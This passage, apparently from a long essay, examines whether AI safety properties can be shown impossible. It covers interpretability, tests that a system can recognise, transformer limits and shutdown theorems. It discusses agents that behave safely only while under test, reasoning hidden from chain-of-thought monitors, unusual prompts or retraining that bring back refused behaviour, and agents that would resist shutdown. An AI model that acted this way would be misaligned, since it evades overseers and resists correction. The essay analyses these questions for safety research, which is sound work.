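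The paper also considers an average case, with models of the form f(t) = atⁿ − t, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take n = 2, an applicant at t = 1, and a baseline that is −0.8 half the time and 0.8 the other half. The attribution then has the wrong sign about 31% of the time, indicating that the output is rising when it is falling, or the reverse. The paper states that the error rate is always above 25% if the baseline average of tⁿ lies between ½ and 1, but this needs a further condition. If the baseline is always 0.8, the average of t² is 0.64, which is within that range, but the error rate is only about 2%.

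These methods are reliable for the narrower class of linear models, and anyone can see from a model's formula whether it is linear. Different evidence also helps. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the applicant's exact position, gives the right answer for small enough changes, although how small depends on the model.

The most direct remedy is to change the feature, run the model again and see what happens. This doesn't require looking inside, but the output might dip sharply between two values the user tries. Suppose the user knows that the output never changes by more than 10 per unit of income, and tries incomes 0.01 apart. Then the output at any income in the tested range is within 0.05 of an output the user has seen. Engineers can often calculate such a limit from a network's parameters without finding out what any neuron represents.

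### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

If attributions fail because they leave out most of the network, examining all of it might work better. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. They checked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the algorithm a network carries out, select only one.

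The main example is a network that computes XOR, so it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm can do this by checking for "either, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

Méloux and colleagues first ran every possible circuit in this network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation. A neuron can have several consistent readings. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has the value 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible pairs. It computes "or" if values above ½ count as "yes", but "and" if only values above 1½ do. The 85 circuits had 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

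They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could be carrying out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced some of the network's internal values and checked whether its output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

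These counts come from particular networks and don't prove a general theorem, but a single network is enough to refute the claim that the standards always select one explanation. It is less clear that this matters for safety. Under all 45,543 readings, the network outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, so an inspector who only needs to know that can ignore the differences. Some readings may also be compatible, since a neuron that stores the sum of two inputs carries the information for both "or" and "and". Having multiple explanations becomes a problem when they differ on something the inspector needs to know, such as what the network will do after engineers modify it.

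Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which explanations only have to help people predict and control a network. Kästner and Crook (2024) set a higher standard in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, arguing that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole and that researchers should therefore pursue mechanistic interpretability. Someone who agrees has more reason to worry about having thousands of incompatible explanations.

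Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. Preferring small circuits also means assuming that training makes networks compute with few components, which people can only learn by studying trained networks. A stricter standard would require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out. This standard doesn't depend on what networks are like, because it is a requirement on explanations, but nobody has shown that only one explanation would meet it.

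### Matching a network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that shows a further problem with starting from an algorithm. In one of its examples, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply the name "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task determines whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, then outputs the other name.

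To test whether a model uses this algorithm, researchers run the model on two sentences, one of each pattern. They transfer the part of its internal state that is supposed to represent the pattern from one run to the other. Since this information may be spread over many neurons, they first use an *alignment map* to translate the state into new coordinates, then swap some of the coordinates and translate the result back. If the model then gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap, this is evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

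Sutter and colleagues prove that if researchers may use any reversible map, they can match a network perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. There are at most as many possible inputs as there are whole numbers.
2. Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
3. In every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
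5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the theorem holds. A sufficiently complicated map can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. It can recover the input from the internal state, compute the algorithm's output, and select a state that makes the network produce that output.

The matches in Sutter and colleagues' experiments did not depend on the last assumption. Using complicated maps, the researchers perfectly matched the algorithm for the names task to untrained language models with random parameters. Since these models don't use the algorithm, a perfect match is no evidence that a model uses it if the map can be as complicated as researchers like.

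Allowing only linear maps, which work much like rotations, improves the test. With these maps, the match improved during training roughly as the model got better at the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they cannot formally justify the preference. Researchers usually justify it with the hypothesis that networks store information along directions in the space of their internal states. There is evidence for this, but also evidence that networks store some information in other ways.

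Here the restriction does depend on what trained networks are like inside. It also creates a circular problem, because researchers often study how networks store information using methods that already assume an answer. Testing on new cases partly avoids this problem, since it requires no assumption about how networks store information. When the test sentences contained names that were not used to fit the map, the match became poor. This suggests that the map had captured facts about particular names instead of a general mechanism.

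### Tests that a system can recognise

Santos-Grueiro's theorem about behavioural tests uses the same argument. It assumes that two possible systems behave identically in everything the evaluator sees but differently elsewhere. A transcript's probability is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the system's replies, so each transcript has the same probability for both systems.

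The assumption is just that the required pair exists, so the result matters only if real systems could be like this. Santos-Grueiro illustrates the danger with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests but are missing half the time in later use. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails.

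| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in later use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful when there are guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

A hundred thousand test runs of each agent did not reveal the difference, and more runs of the same kind would not have helped. The evaluator could have found it by removing the guardrails in some tests.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between testing and use. Let I be the information, in bits, that everything the system observes gives it about which of the two it is in, if both are equally likely beforehand. I is 0 if the system can't tell at all and 1 if it can always tell. Let V be the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any kind of action. Then

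V ≤ √(2I).

If I is 0.005, V is at most 0.1, so something the system does in 1% of tests will happen in at most 11% of real cases. Evaluators can therefore make tests more informative by making them more like real use, for example by replaying real conversations. To do this, they need to know about the tests and the circumstances of use, but not about the system's internals. It is much harder when nobody can safely stage the dangerous situation, such as giving a system real control of a power grid.

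Evaluators could also rely on simplicity, since a rule that applies only during tests is more complicated than one that always applies. Santos-Grueiro answers that ordinary training on about 1,500 examples was enough to make a small language model switch between two harmless behaviours, depending on whether its instructions mentioned an evaluation. But those examples were designed to teach it to switch. Researchers have to study what training does to networks to know how often it produces such switches unintentionally.

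Recording a system's internal activity, as Santos-Grueiro suggests, can distinguish a dangerous system from a safe one that gives identical answers if the two compute those answers in different ways. But if the dangerous system differs only in having a few extra neurons that stay inactive throughout the tests, the recordings would look the same. The systems' parameters would still differ, but an inspector would have to find the extra neurons and understand what they do.

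### Endless hypotheses

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, draws a much stronger conclusion. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article from January 2025, Arvan calls AI alignment "a fool's errand". A language model can face an endless variety of situations, and researchers can only ever observe a few of them. Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned:

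- Tell humans the truth.
- Tell humans the truth until gaining power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie.

Everything researchers could observe before that date fits both rules. The date has passed, but anyone can write a similar rule with a later date. According to Arvan, examining a model's internals doesn't help, because the evidence found there also comes from a limited number of situations. He concludes that nobody can reliably tell what a model has learned until it misbehaves.

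The argument adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if people examine it before some future date and find it green, or if they don't examine it by then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue. Goodman asked why the evidence supports predicting that they will be green instead.

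An obvious objection to Arvan's argument is that it would rule out all empirical science. The evidence that bread is nourishing also fits the hypothesis that bread is nourishing until next Tuesday and poisonous afterwards. A language model's huge number of parameters makes no difference, since we can invent such hypotheses even about a light switch. If we can still know that bread will be nourishing next week, the mere existence of endless rival hypotheses does not prevent knowledge.

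Arvan does not respond to this objection in the article. His best answer might be that language models, unlike bread, can recognise tests and have deceived people, which gives us a particular reason to suspect that they are behaving well only for now. This concern is serious, but it relies on observations of how models have behaved, and those observations would not support it if we could never predict a model's behaviour from finite evidence. Arvan also proposes to deal with AI as societies deal with people, through policing and incentives. This has the same problem, because a model might respond to incentives only until some later date.

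Infinitely many bad hypotheses can still have a small combined probability. Suppose we give a 90% probability to the hypothesis that a model always tells the truth, and divide the other 10% among infinitely many rivals, with 5% for "lies from day 1", 2.5% for "lies from day 2", and so on, halving each time. If the model tells the truth for five days, the first five rivals are false, and the rest have a combined probability of about 0.3%. Someone who began with other probabilities could reach a very different conclusion, so we need to justify the ones we choose.

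Brcic and Yampolskiy classify Goodman's puzzle under induction, a category they separate from indistinguishability. When a method can't distinguish two systems, more evidence of the same kind won't tell them apart. In Goodman's puzzle, by contrast, each hypothesis that names a date is refuted once that date passes, though others always remain. Brcic and Yampolskiy also describe the "no free lunch" theorems as a formal version of the puzzle. Those theorems treat all problems as equally likely, so learning becomes possible when there are grounds for treating some as more likely than others.

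A preference for simple hypotheses could provide such grounds, but what counts as simple depends on the language. Someone who grew up with the word "grue" would need to mention a date to define "green". Goodman's own solution was to prefer terms that people have long used in successful predictions, which favours "green" over "grue". Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, finds it surprising that philosophers have neglected this solution. Terms for what goes on inside a neural network have a much shorter record of such use than terms for colours.

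People who know how a model works can do better than this for Arvan's example. A typical language model has fixed parameters and no internal clock, so it can respond to the date only if something in its input indicates the date. Testers can therefore write prompts that give a future date and see whether the model starts to lie. If the model can detect that the date is fake, they face Santos-Grueiro's problem of tests that a system can recognise. They can then make the test more convincing or look in the parameters for whatever responds to the date.

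## Whether learned systems have a nature that limits them

Examining a model's parameters may show why that model behaves as it does, but a claim about what no learned system could do must rest on something they all share. Anyone who thinks such claims depend on knowing essences must name a kind the systems belong to, find features a system couldn't lose without leaving that kind, and derive the limit from those features. For gold, chemists identified both the kind and the feature. For AI, even choosing the kind is hard, because a single chatbot is at once a particular set of numbers, a transformer, a product of a certain sort of training, an assistant, and a running program.

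### Five ways to define the class

Suppose five guards each carry a key, and one of the keys opens a vault. Sometimes two guards swap keys, and a log records every swap. A company wants an AI monitor that reads the log and always correctly identifies who has the vault key, however long the log is. Whether such a monitor is impossible depends on which systems the company will consider.

| What defines the class | Members | Is a perfect monitor impossible? |
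|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | One network, run in one way | Yes, if it gets even one log wrong |
| Architecture | Fixed-depth transformers that answer at once | Yes, under a standard hardness assumption |
| Training method | Networks that people train by gradient descent | No, because some of these networks can keep a running record |
| Function served | Systems that monitor key logs | No, because a few lines of ordinary code can do it |
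| Any physical computer | Everything from laptops to data centres | No, because a laptop can run that code |

Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce errors. It works on many designs, including recurrent networks, which read their input one entry at a time and update a memory as they go.

In the first row, "impossible" means little more than "doesn't happen". A network with exactly these weights, run in this way, always gives the same answer to the same log, so a network that answered correctly would have to be a different one. If we define a class this narrowly, every failure of its only member counts as necessary.

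Widening a class of systems makes it harder to show that no member has a given property, because one exception refutes the claim. But a wider class makes it easier to show that no method can verify the property in every member, because the method must be right about more systems. The class of all programs therefore suited the theorems about oversight, but it would be hopeless for showing that a perfect key monitor cannot exist.

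### Why fixed depth is a limit

A transformer passes its input through a series of layers, each of which processes every part of the input at once. The number of layers is fixed, however long the input is, so a longer input gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

This office can answer some questions easily. To find out whether a guard named Ann took part in more than half of the swaps, each clerk checks one entry and another clerk counts the results. Finding the vault key is harder, because its position after the 500th swap depends on where it was after the 499th. The clerks can save time by working out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring swaps, then combining those results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for a log of about 1,000 swaps and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the log, but it has no upper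 limit.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that fixed-depth transformers that answer without first generating intermediate steps can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates compute "and", "or", "not" and majority. Roughly, the proof replaces each layer with a shallow circuit and joins these circuits together, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have at most about log n bits for an input of length n.

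Tracking the vault key is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, which contains TC⁰ and may be larger. With four guards instead of five, fixed-depth circuits are enough. If the two classes differ, no fixed-depth transformer that answers at once is a perfect monitor. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, but no one had proved it when Kolaitis and Sengupta surveyed the field in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026). It was still unknown whether TC⁰ contains everything in P, which would make NC¹ and TC⁰ the same.

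Merrill and Sabharwal also stated that their result applies only to large enough inputs and doesn't cover a transformer that reads its own earlier output.

### How written steps lifted the limit

Chatbots write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, reading their earlier output to produce each new token. Developers can therefore let a model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that this removes the limit if the model may write enough steps. In t written steps, a suitable transformer can do whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, does in t steps. To track the vault key, the monitor writes down the current holder after each swap, so each step requires only the previous holder and one new entry.

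A transformer that writes only about log n steps gains very little. With about n steps, it can track anything that has a fixed number of states, such as the vault key, and with a polynomial number it can solve exactly the problems in P. These proofs use an idealised form of attention and a slightly more flexible version of one standard component, so they show what some transformers could do, not what training will produce.

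The earlier limit had seemed to match experience. In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal could still cite tests in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed at this sort of problem. The following year OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before answering, and other companies soon built similar ones. The 2022 theorem still holds, but its limit applies to fixed-depth transformers that answer at once, and these newer systems do not fit that description. The theorem therefore did not justify concluding that language models could never track a long series of changes.

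Some limits survive the change. For example, 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether certain logical formulas can be made true, is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, a transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps can't solve every case of it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96%, up from 95% before Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture, but down from 97% before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. This limit therefore has good support, but it applies equally to a laptop running ordinary code, so we learn little from it about what is special about transformers.

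Removing one limit can also introduce another. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with an unlimited number of written steps can simulate every Turing machine. This class of transformers then contains a counterpart of every program, so the theorems of Turing and Rice apply to it in full.

### Which features carry the limit

Real logs are finite, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how long an input a fixed number of layers can handle. For tasks like tracking the vault key, 32 layers are enough for 107 symbols and 80 layers for about 440,000, with every four extra layers roughly doubling the length. If the guards make ten swaps a day, a suitable 32-layer monitor that answers at once would work for about eleven days, and an 80-layer one for about 120 years. The company would probably be satisfied with the second monitor, even though a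 perfect one of that design is impossible. The calculation shows only that suitable parameters exist, but in experiments the depth networks needed to learn such tasks closely matched the theory.

Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a transformer can handle inputs of any length if it repeats a block of layers about log n times, where n is the input length. This design, called a looped transformer, has a fixed set of parameters and needs no written steps, so the limit applies only to transformers that answer at once and have a fixed depth.

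In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically for the features that matter. They studied transformers that receive extra blank symbols as working space, and varied one part of the description after another. The type of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different places in its input, made no difference, and neither did the network's width, as long as the network could tell input positions apart. Depth and numerical precision did matter. For example, if every number in the network has a fixed number of bits, a transformer of fixed depth can't even determine for every log whether Ann took part in more than half of the swaps. The proof of this limit needs no hardness assumption.

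This is close to what the essence-based view requires, since it separates the features that produce a limit from those that merely accompany it. But engineers can change these features, and doing so can make a system more or less safe. For example, many overseers hope to catch dangerous plans by reading a model's chain of thought. Fixed depth helps them, because a network that can do only a little sequential work per token has to write something down to do more. What it writes may be misleading or in code, but overseers can still inspect it.

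A looped transformer can do more of this work without writing it out as text. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) describe a family of such networks with an adjustable number of loops per token. A computation that takes 10,000 tokens with one loop per token takes about 100 tokens with 100 loops, and the intermediate steps stay in the network's internal state. The construction assumes that the input is already in the network's memory in a special arrangement, and Zhou and Lu present the implications for practical models as conjectures. Still, it shows that "long reasoning always leaves long text" can be true of one class of transformers but false of a closely related one.

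### What "cannot" means for a model that people can change

Even with a single model, one must decide what to hold fixed. In their account of what it means for a model to be able to do something, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and parameters. They treat everything else, such as the prompt's wording and the method of choosing each token, as background conditions. Reliable success under some background conditions isn't enough to show that a model can do a task. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer, but not because it can add.

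Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about trying. They say that a model tries to do a task when aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output, and they don't assume that it has a mind. One test is to change the question. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, and if "plus" replaces the plus sign, its answer will stay the same. The model that repeats 57 fails this test. Their account is then:

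M can do φ ⟺ there are background conditions B under which, reliably, if M tries to do φ, M succeeds.

The account is about what models can do, but negating it gives a meaning for "cannot":

M cannot do φ ⟺ under *all* background conditions B, M does not reliably succeed when it tries.

This is a strong claim. Suppose a chatbot fails to track the vault key when it has to answer at once but succeeds when a prompt tells it to write down each step. Harding and Sharadin would say that it has the ability and the first prompt failed to bring it out. Testers who have tried a few hundred prompts without success have therefore examined only a small part of what "cannot" covers. Refusals are even weaker evidence of inability because, on this account, training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries. This is why an unusual prompt can sometimes recover the behaviour.

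If a filter blocks every harmful answer from a model, a product that combines the two cannot give a harmful answer, but the model itself still can. Anyone who copies the model without the filter gets that ability too.

Further training is a harder case. Harding and Sharadin treat a retrained model as a new model, and they say much the same about models inside complex software that chains many calls together. "This model cannot design a toxin" could then be true but not reassuring, because anyone who downloads the model might need only an afternoon of training to obtain one that can. They do allow that if a little training brings out a skill, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it, and they suggest measuring how hard the skill is to elicit by the amount of training needed.

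A claim that a model cannot do something is more useful if it states how much people could spend modifying the model. Let V(M, c) be the class of all systems that people could make from a model M by spending at most c on training and tools. A developer could then claim that, for a stated c, no system in V(M, c) can design a toxin. When c is zero, the class contains only M. As c grows, so does the class, and with enough training M's original parameters hardly matter, so the claim is about the whole architecture. If c also covers any tools that money can buy, the claim is about computers in general. If a developer says only that M "cannot" design a toxin, people have to guess the value of c, and the developer and a critic may well assume different values.

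### What makers know about the things they make

Perhaps developers are in a better position than anyone else to say what AI systems are. In 2003 the philosopher Amie Thomasson argued that makers have a special kind of knowledge about artefacts. In outline:

1. Something is a chair only if somebody made it with a largely successful intention to make a chair.
2. Having that intention requires some idea of which features make a thing a chair.
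3. So the makers of chairs, as a group, cannot be completely wrong about what those features are.

Unlike chairs, gold does not depend on anyone's intentions to be what it is, and for thousands of years nobody who handled it knew its atomic number. If Thomasson is right, and AI systems are artefacts in the same sense as chairs, people can learn what AI systems essentially are by asking those who build them.

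The obvious objection is that nobody specified the inner workings of a learned system. Lance Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that people knew how most well-designed programs worked, or at least were supposed to work, but that we cannot understand how neural networks compute what they do. Training a network is in some ways more like breeding sheepdogs than like carpentry. A breeder knows what the dogs are for and chooses which ones to breed, but doesn't need to know anything about their genes.

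This objection does not refute Thomasson, whose argument is about what makes a thing a chair, not everything that is true of chairs. A carpenter may know what makes something a chair but nothing about the cells in its wood. Similarly, developers fully specify some things, such as the number of layers, the type of attention and the training procedure, and they can hardly be wrong that these make a network a transformer of a certain design. But a claim such as "systems like this always end up deceiving people" depends on the algorithm the network learns, and making the system gives developers no special insight into that algorithm.

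Makers can also be ignorant of what follows from features they chose. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 knew that its depth was fixed, but it was five years before Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this confines it to TC⁰. So even where Thomasson's argument works, it shows only that makers have authority over the definition, and the consequences still have to be discovered.

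A further problem is that when makers define a kind of system by its success, the definition does not limit how any model behaves. If a company counts only honest models as "assistants", every assistant is necessarily honest, and the company knows this. The deceptive model that OpenAI scrapped in the autumn of 2026 would not have counted as an assistant under this definition, but it would have been just as deceptive.

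### Looking for a nature inside the network

If makers can't supply the nature of learned systems, interpretability researchers might discover it, as chemists did for gold. By Mallozzi's standard, they would need to find one underlying property that explains many of the kind's other typical features. Fixed depth is a plausible candidate for one kind of network. It explains why these networks can't track long series of changes in a single pass and why writing out intermediate steps helps so much. It is also connected to how efficiently they train, because a network with few sequential steps can process a whole text at once. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated in 2022 that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and they called this the parallelism tradeoff. But they found the limit by analysing the design on paper, without having to examine a trained network,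 whereas chemists had to experiment on gold.

A discovery about what networks *learn* would be more like chemistry. Researchers might find, for example, that every large language model they examine develops the same internal mechanism for recognising when it is being tested, and that this mechanism explains much of the models' behaviour. One difficulty is that more than one algorithm can meet the usual standards of explanation even for a tiny network, as Méloux and colleagues found. Even if researchers overcame this difficulty, they would still have to show that a network without the mechanism could not be a large language model.

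AI designs aren't separated by gaps the way chemical elements are. A gold atom has 79 protons, a mercury atom has 80, and no atom has a number in between. Zhou and Lu's networks range from reasoning mostly in text to reasoning mostly in hidden states, and changing only the number of loops moves a network along that range. The same network can also belong to two kinds. A looped transformer that always repeats its layers ten times does exactly what an ordinary transformer with ten times as many layers could do. Engineers can also build exceptions on purpose. Once researchers publish a mechanism that all current models share, somebody can try to train a model that lacks it.

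Biology may be a better comparison than chemistry. Biologists can confidently predict that the next tiger they see will have stripes, but a tiger without stripes would still be a tiger. Interpretability research could well produce similar knowledge about learned systems. This would be valuable for safety, because a developer who knows that models of some type nearly always learn to recognise tests will design better tests. But it wouldn't show that an exception is impossible. An impossibility claim about all learned systems looks even harder to support, since they include everything from a chatbot to a straight line fitted to ten data points. The only thing these systems clearly share is that their parameters come from training.

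### Essence as a choice of definition

Some philosophers doubt that even gold has an essence independent of how people talk. In 1989 Alan Sidelle defended conventionalism, the view that necessary truths come from our own rules for classifying things. According to Sidelle, the "if P, then necessarily P" premise in Kripke's deduction about gold reflects our decision to use the word "gold" for whatever has the same microscopic structure as our samples. Nothing with a different structure would count as gold. Our rule makes structure decisive, and experiments then tell us what the structure is.

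Conventionalists can accept that facts do not depend on words, although a common worry about conventionalism is that it implies otherwise. A new rule for using the word "gold" would change which things the word applies to, but it would not add a proton to any atom. Likewise, redefining "transformer" would not make any network better at tracking keys.

Whatever the truth about gold, conventionalism is attractive for classes of AI systems. Nobody dug up transformers and wondered what they were. Theorists chose the description "fixed depth, about log n bits of precision, answers at once" because it was close to real systems and simple enough for proofs. If the essence of the class is just that description, then to know the essence is to know a definition, and the essence-based view comes very close to the view that a conflict between requirements is enough. Let D be the definition of a class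 and S the safety property. An essentialist would say that nothing could be D and have S, because of what it is to be D. Someone who relies on conflicts would say

D, S ⊢ contradiction.

Both sides would offer the same proof. For the key monitor, D is the description of the transformer and S is the requirement to name the right guard for every log. Both sides would also have to assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

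Essentialists and conventionalists could still disagree about whether some definitions are better than others. An essentialist will say that "fixed-depth network" comes closer to a real kind than "network whose name begins with C", because the first supports theorems and predictions and the second supports almost none. A conventionalist can accept this contrast but explain it by saying that people choose a definition without choosing what follows from it, and that much more follows from some definitions than from others. For example, Svete and colleagues didn't decide that depth matters and the type of attention doesn't. Which explanation is right makes no practical difference to someone who wants to know whether a proof covers a particular system.

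How much a limit matters depends on how easily developers can build systems outside the class. A limit that follows from a definition is permanent for everything that fits the definition, but developers can build something else, as they did when they let models write out their reasoning. Written steps take time and computing power, however, and looping may make networks harder to train because, as Zhou and Lu point out, training a model to predict the next token gives no direct guidance about the hidden steps. If every alternative to a class were too slow or too expensive to train, the class's limits would constrain real systems almost as firmly as limits on all AI. That constraint would depend on engineering and budgets, and a cheaper training method could remove it.

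## Whether finding no conflict shows that a safety property is possible

Failing to find a contradiction in a safety property usually doesn't show that the property is possible, though people often give this reply when someone calls a property impossible. On the necessity-first approach, anything that conflicts with no necessary truth is possible, so the reply would settle the matter if people knew there was no conflict, but usually they know only that they haven't noticed one.

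In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published axioms from which he hoped to derive all of arithmetic. They implied that there is a set for every condition anyone can state. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Frege had not noticed this contradiction in the nine years before the letter, so his axioms had looked the same to him as consistent ones would have.

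Computers have the same difficulty. Suppose people write their requirements in the standard language of logic and have a program list everything that follows. If the requirements conflict, the program will eventually print a contradiction. If they don't, the search may go on forever, and nobody watching can tell whether it just needs more time. A program can therefore confirm any conflict, but a theorem that Alonzo Church proved in 1936 implies that no program can confirm consistency in every case. People can still prove that particular requirements are consistent, usually by giving an example that meets them all. For instance, if two people each want the same car for ten hours a day, a timetable that gives each of them ten hours proves that both requirements can be met.

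### Possibilities far from experience

Without such an example, people tend to rely on what seems possible. In 1998 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that this is reliable only for claims close to ordinary life. According to Vallicella's *Notes on van Inwagen on Modal Epistemology*, van Inwagen accepts that we know a table could have stood two feet to the left of where it was, and that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. He is doubtful about more remote claims, such as that iron could be transparent or that souls could exist without bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he compares these judgements to eyesight, because people judge distant objects less reliably than near ones and should withhold judgement beyond some distance.

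Van Inwagen uses Yablo's standard for when imagining a scenario justifies calling it possible, and thinks nobody can imagine remote possibilities in enough detail to meet it. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, reply that the standard is faulty, so failing to meet it doesn't show that we lack knowledge. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* objects that van Inwagen's argument would also threaten everyday knowledge, presumably because nobody imagines every detail of a table being moved either.

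These replies weaken the general argument, but they give no reason to believe a particular remote possibility. Vallicella asks how he can be sure that what he calls possible is not "just a reflection of my ignorance". That question is hard to answer for a kind of machine nobody has built.

Van Inwagen did not write about AI, but the control of AI agents has both near and remote cases. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, is useful and easy to switch off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, says with some confidence that MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and has no way to stop them. People instead dispute whether an agent that can interfere with its off switch can be both useful and easy to switch off.

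### What corrigibility requires

Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or turn it off. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the requirements in 2015. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists them, a corrigible agent must:

1. tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
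4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

Thornley studies a narrower goal, which he calls the shutdown problem. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause that, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Without the competence requirement, the problem would be trivial, since a system that does nothing never interferes with its off switch.

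### Why a useful agent might guard its off switch

Thornley proves three theorems about this problem. Here, an agent's preferences refer to what it reliably chooses, whether or not it has a mind.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to cause it, and its choice affects only how likely the pressing is. The theorem assumes that the agent:

- ranks two options the same way whatever else is available;
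- has a transitive ranking, so if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z;
- thinks at least one step ahead;
- prefers a better chance of an outcome it prefers;
- doesn't mind how probability is divided between outcomes that it ranks equally;
- doesn't mind, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

Any such agent will try to prevent the button press if it prefers to stay on, and to cause it if it prefers to be off. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent does nothing and 10% if it interferes. An agent that prefers to stay on can then raise its chance of staying on from 50% to 90% by interfering.

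An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but the second theorem shows that this lack of preference is rare if the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or ranks them equally. Suppose an agent finds between zero and five facts in a run, which can be short or long, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run.

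The third theorem concerns what the agent will give up. Suppose the agent is patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today, and places no value on an extra day without discoveries.

1. It prefers finding 0 facts today and 101 tomorrow to finding 50 today and 0 tomorrow.
2. It ranks finding 50 today and 0 tomorrow equal to finding 50 today and shutting down before tomorrow's work.
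3. So it prefers 0 today and 101 tomorrow to 50 today followed by shutdown.

The agent will give up all 50 of today's facts if it has to do so to keep the button unpressed, and a more patient agent would give up more.

These results are weaker than a proof that no useful agent is safe to switch off. Thornley doesn't define usefulness in the theorems, but argues separately that useful agents need many preferences and some patience. He concludes that people can be sure an agent won't interfere with the button only if they are sure it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. This uses the theorems as Dardashti recommends, as a list of conditions that a solution might violate.

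### Whether the conditions fit real agents

The most obvious solution is to train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that people could be confident in the result. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy button or talk its users out of pressing the real one. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak to stop it when an opportunity is unusually tempting.

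Thorstad thinks this difficulty matters less than it seems. Thornley's first theorem is about what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human wishes may prefer to comply. Thorstad's dog, for example, wants to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but drops them when told to. The dog doesn't always obey, but Thorstad is confident that it won't eat him. Similarly, it may be hard to build an agent that always does what people want, but it doesn't follow that an agent that sometimes disobeys would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

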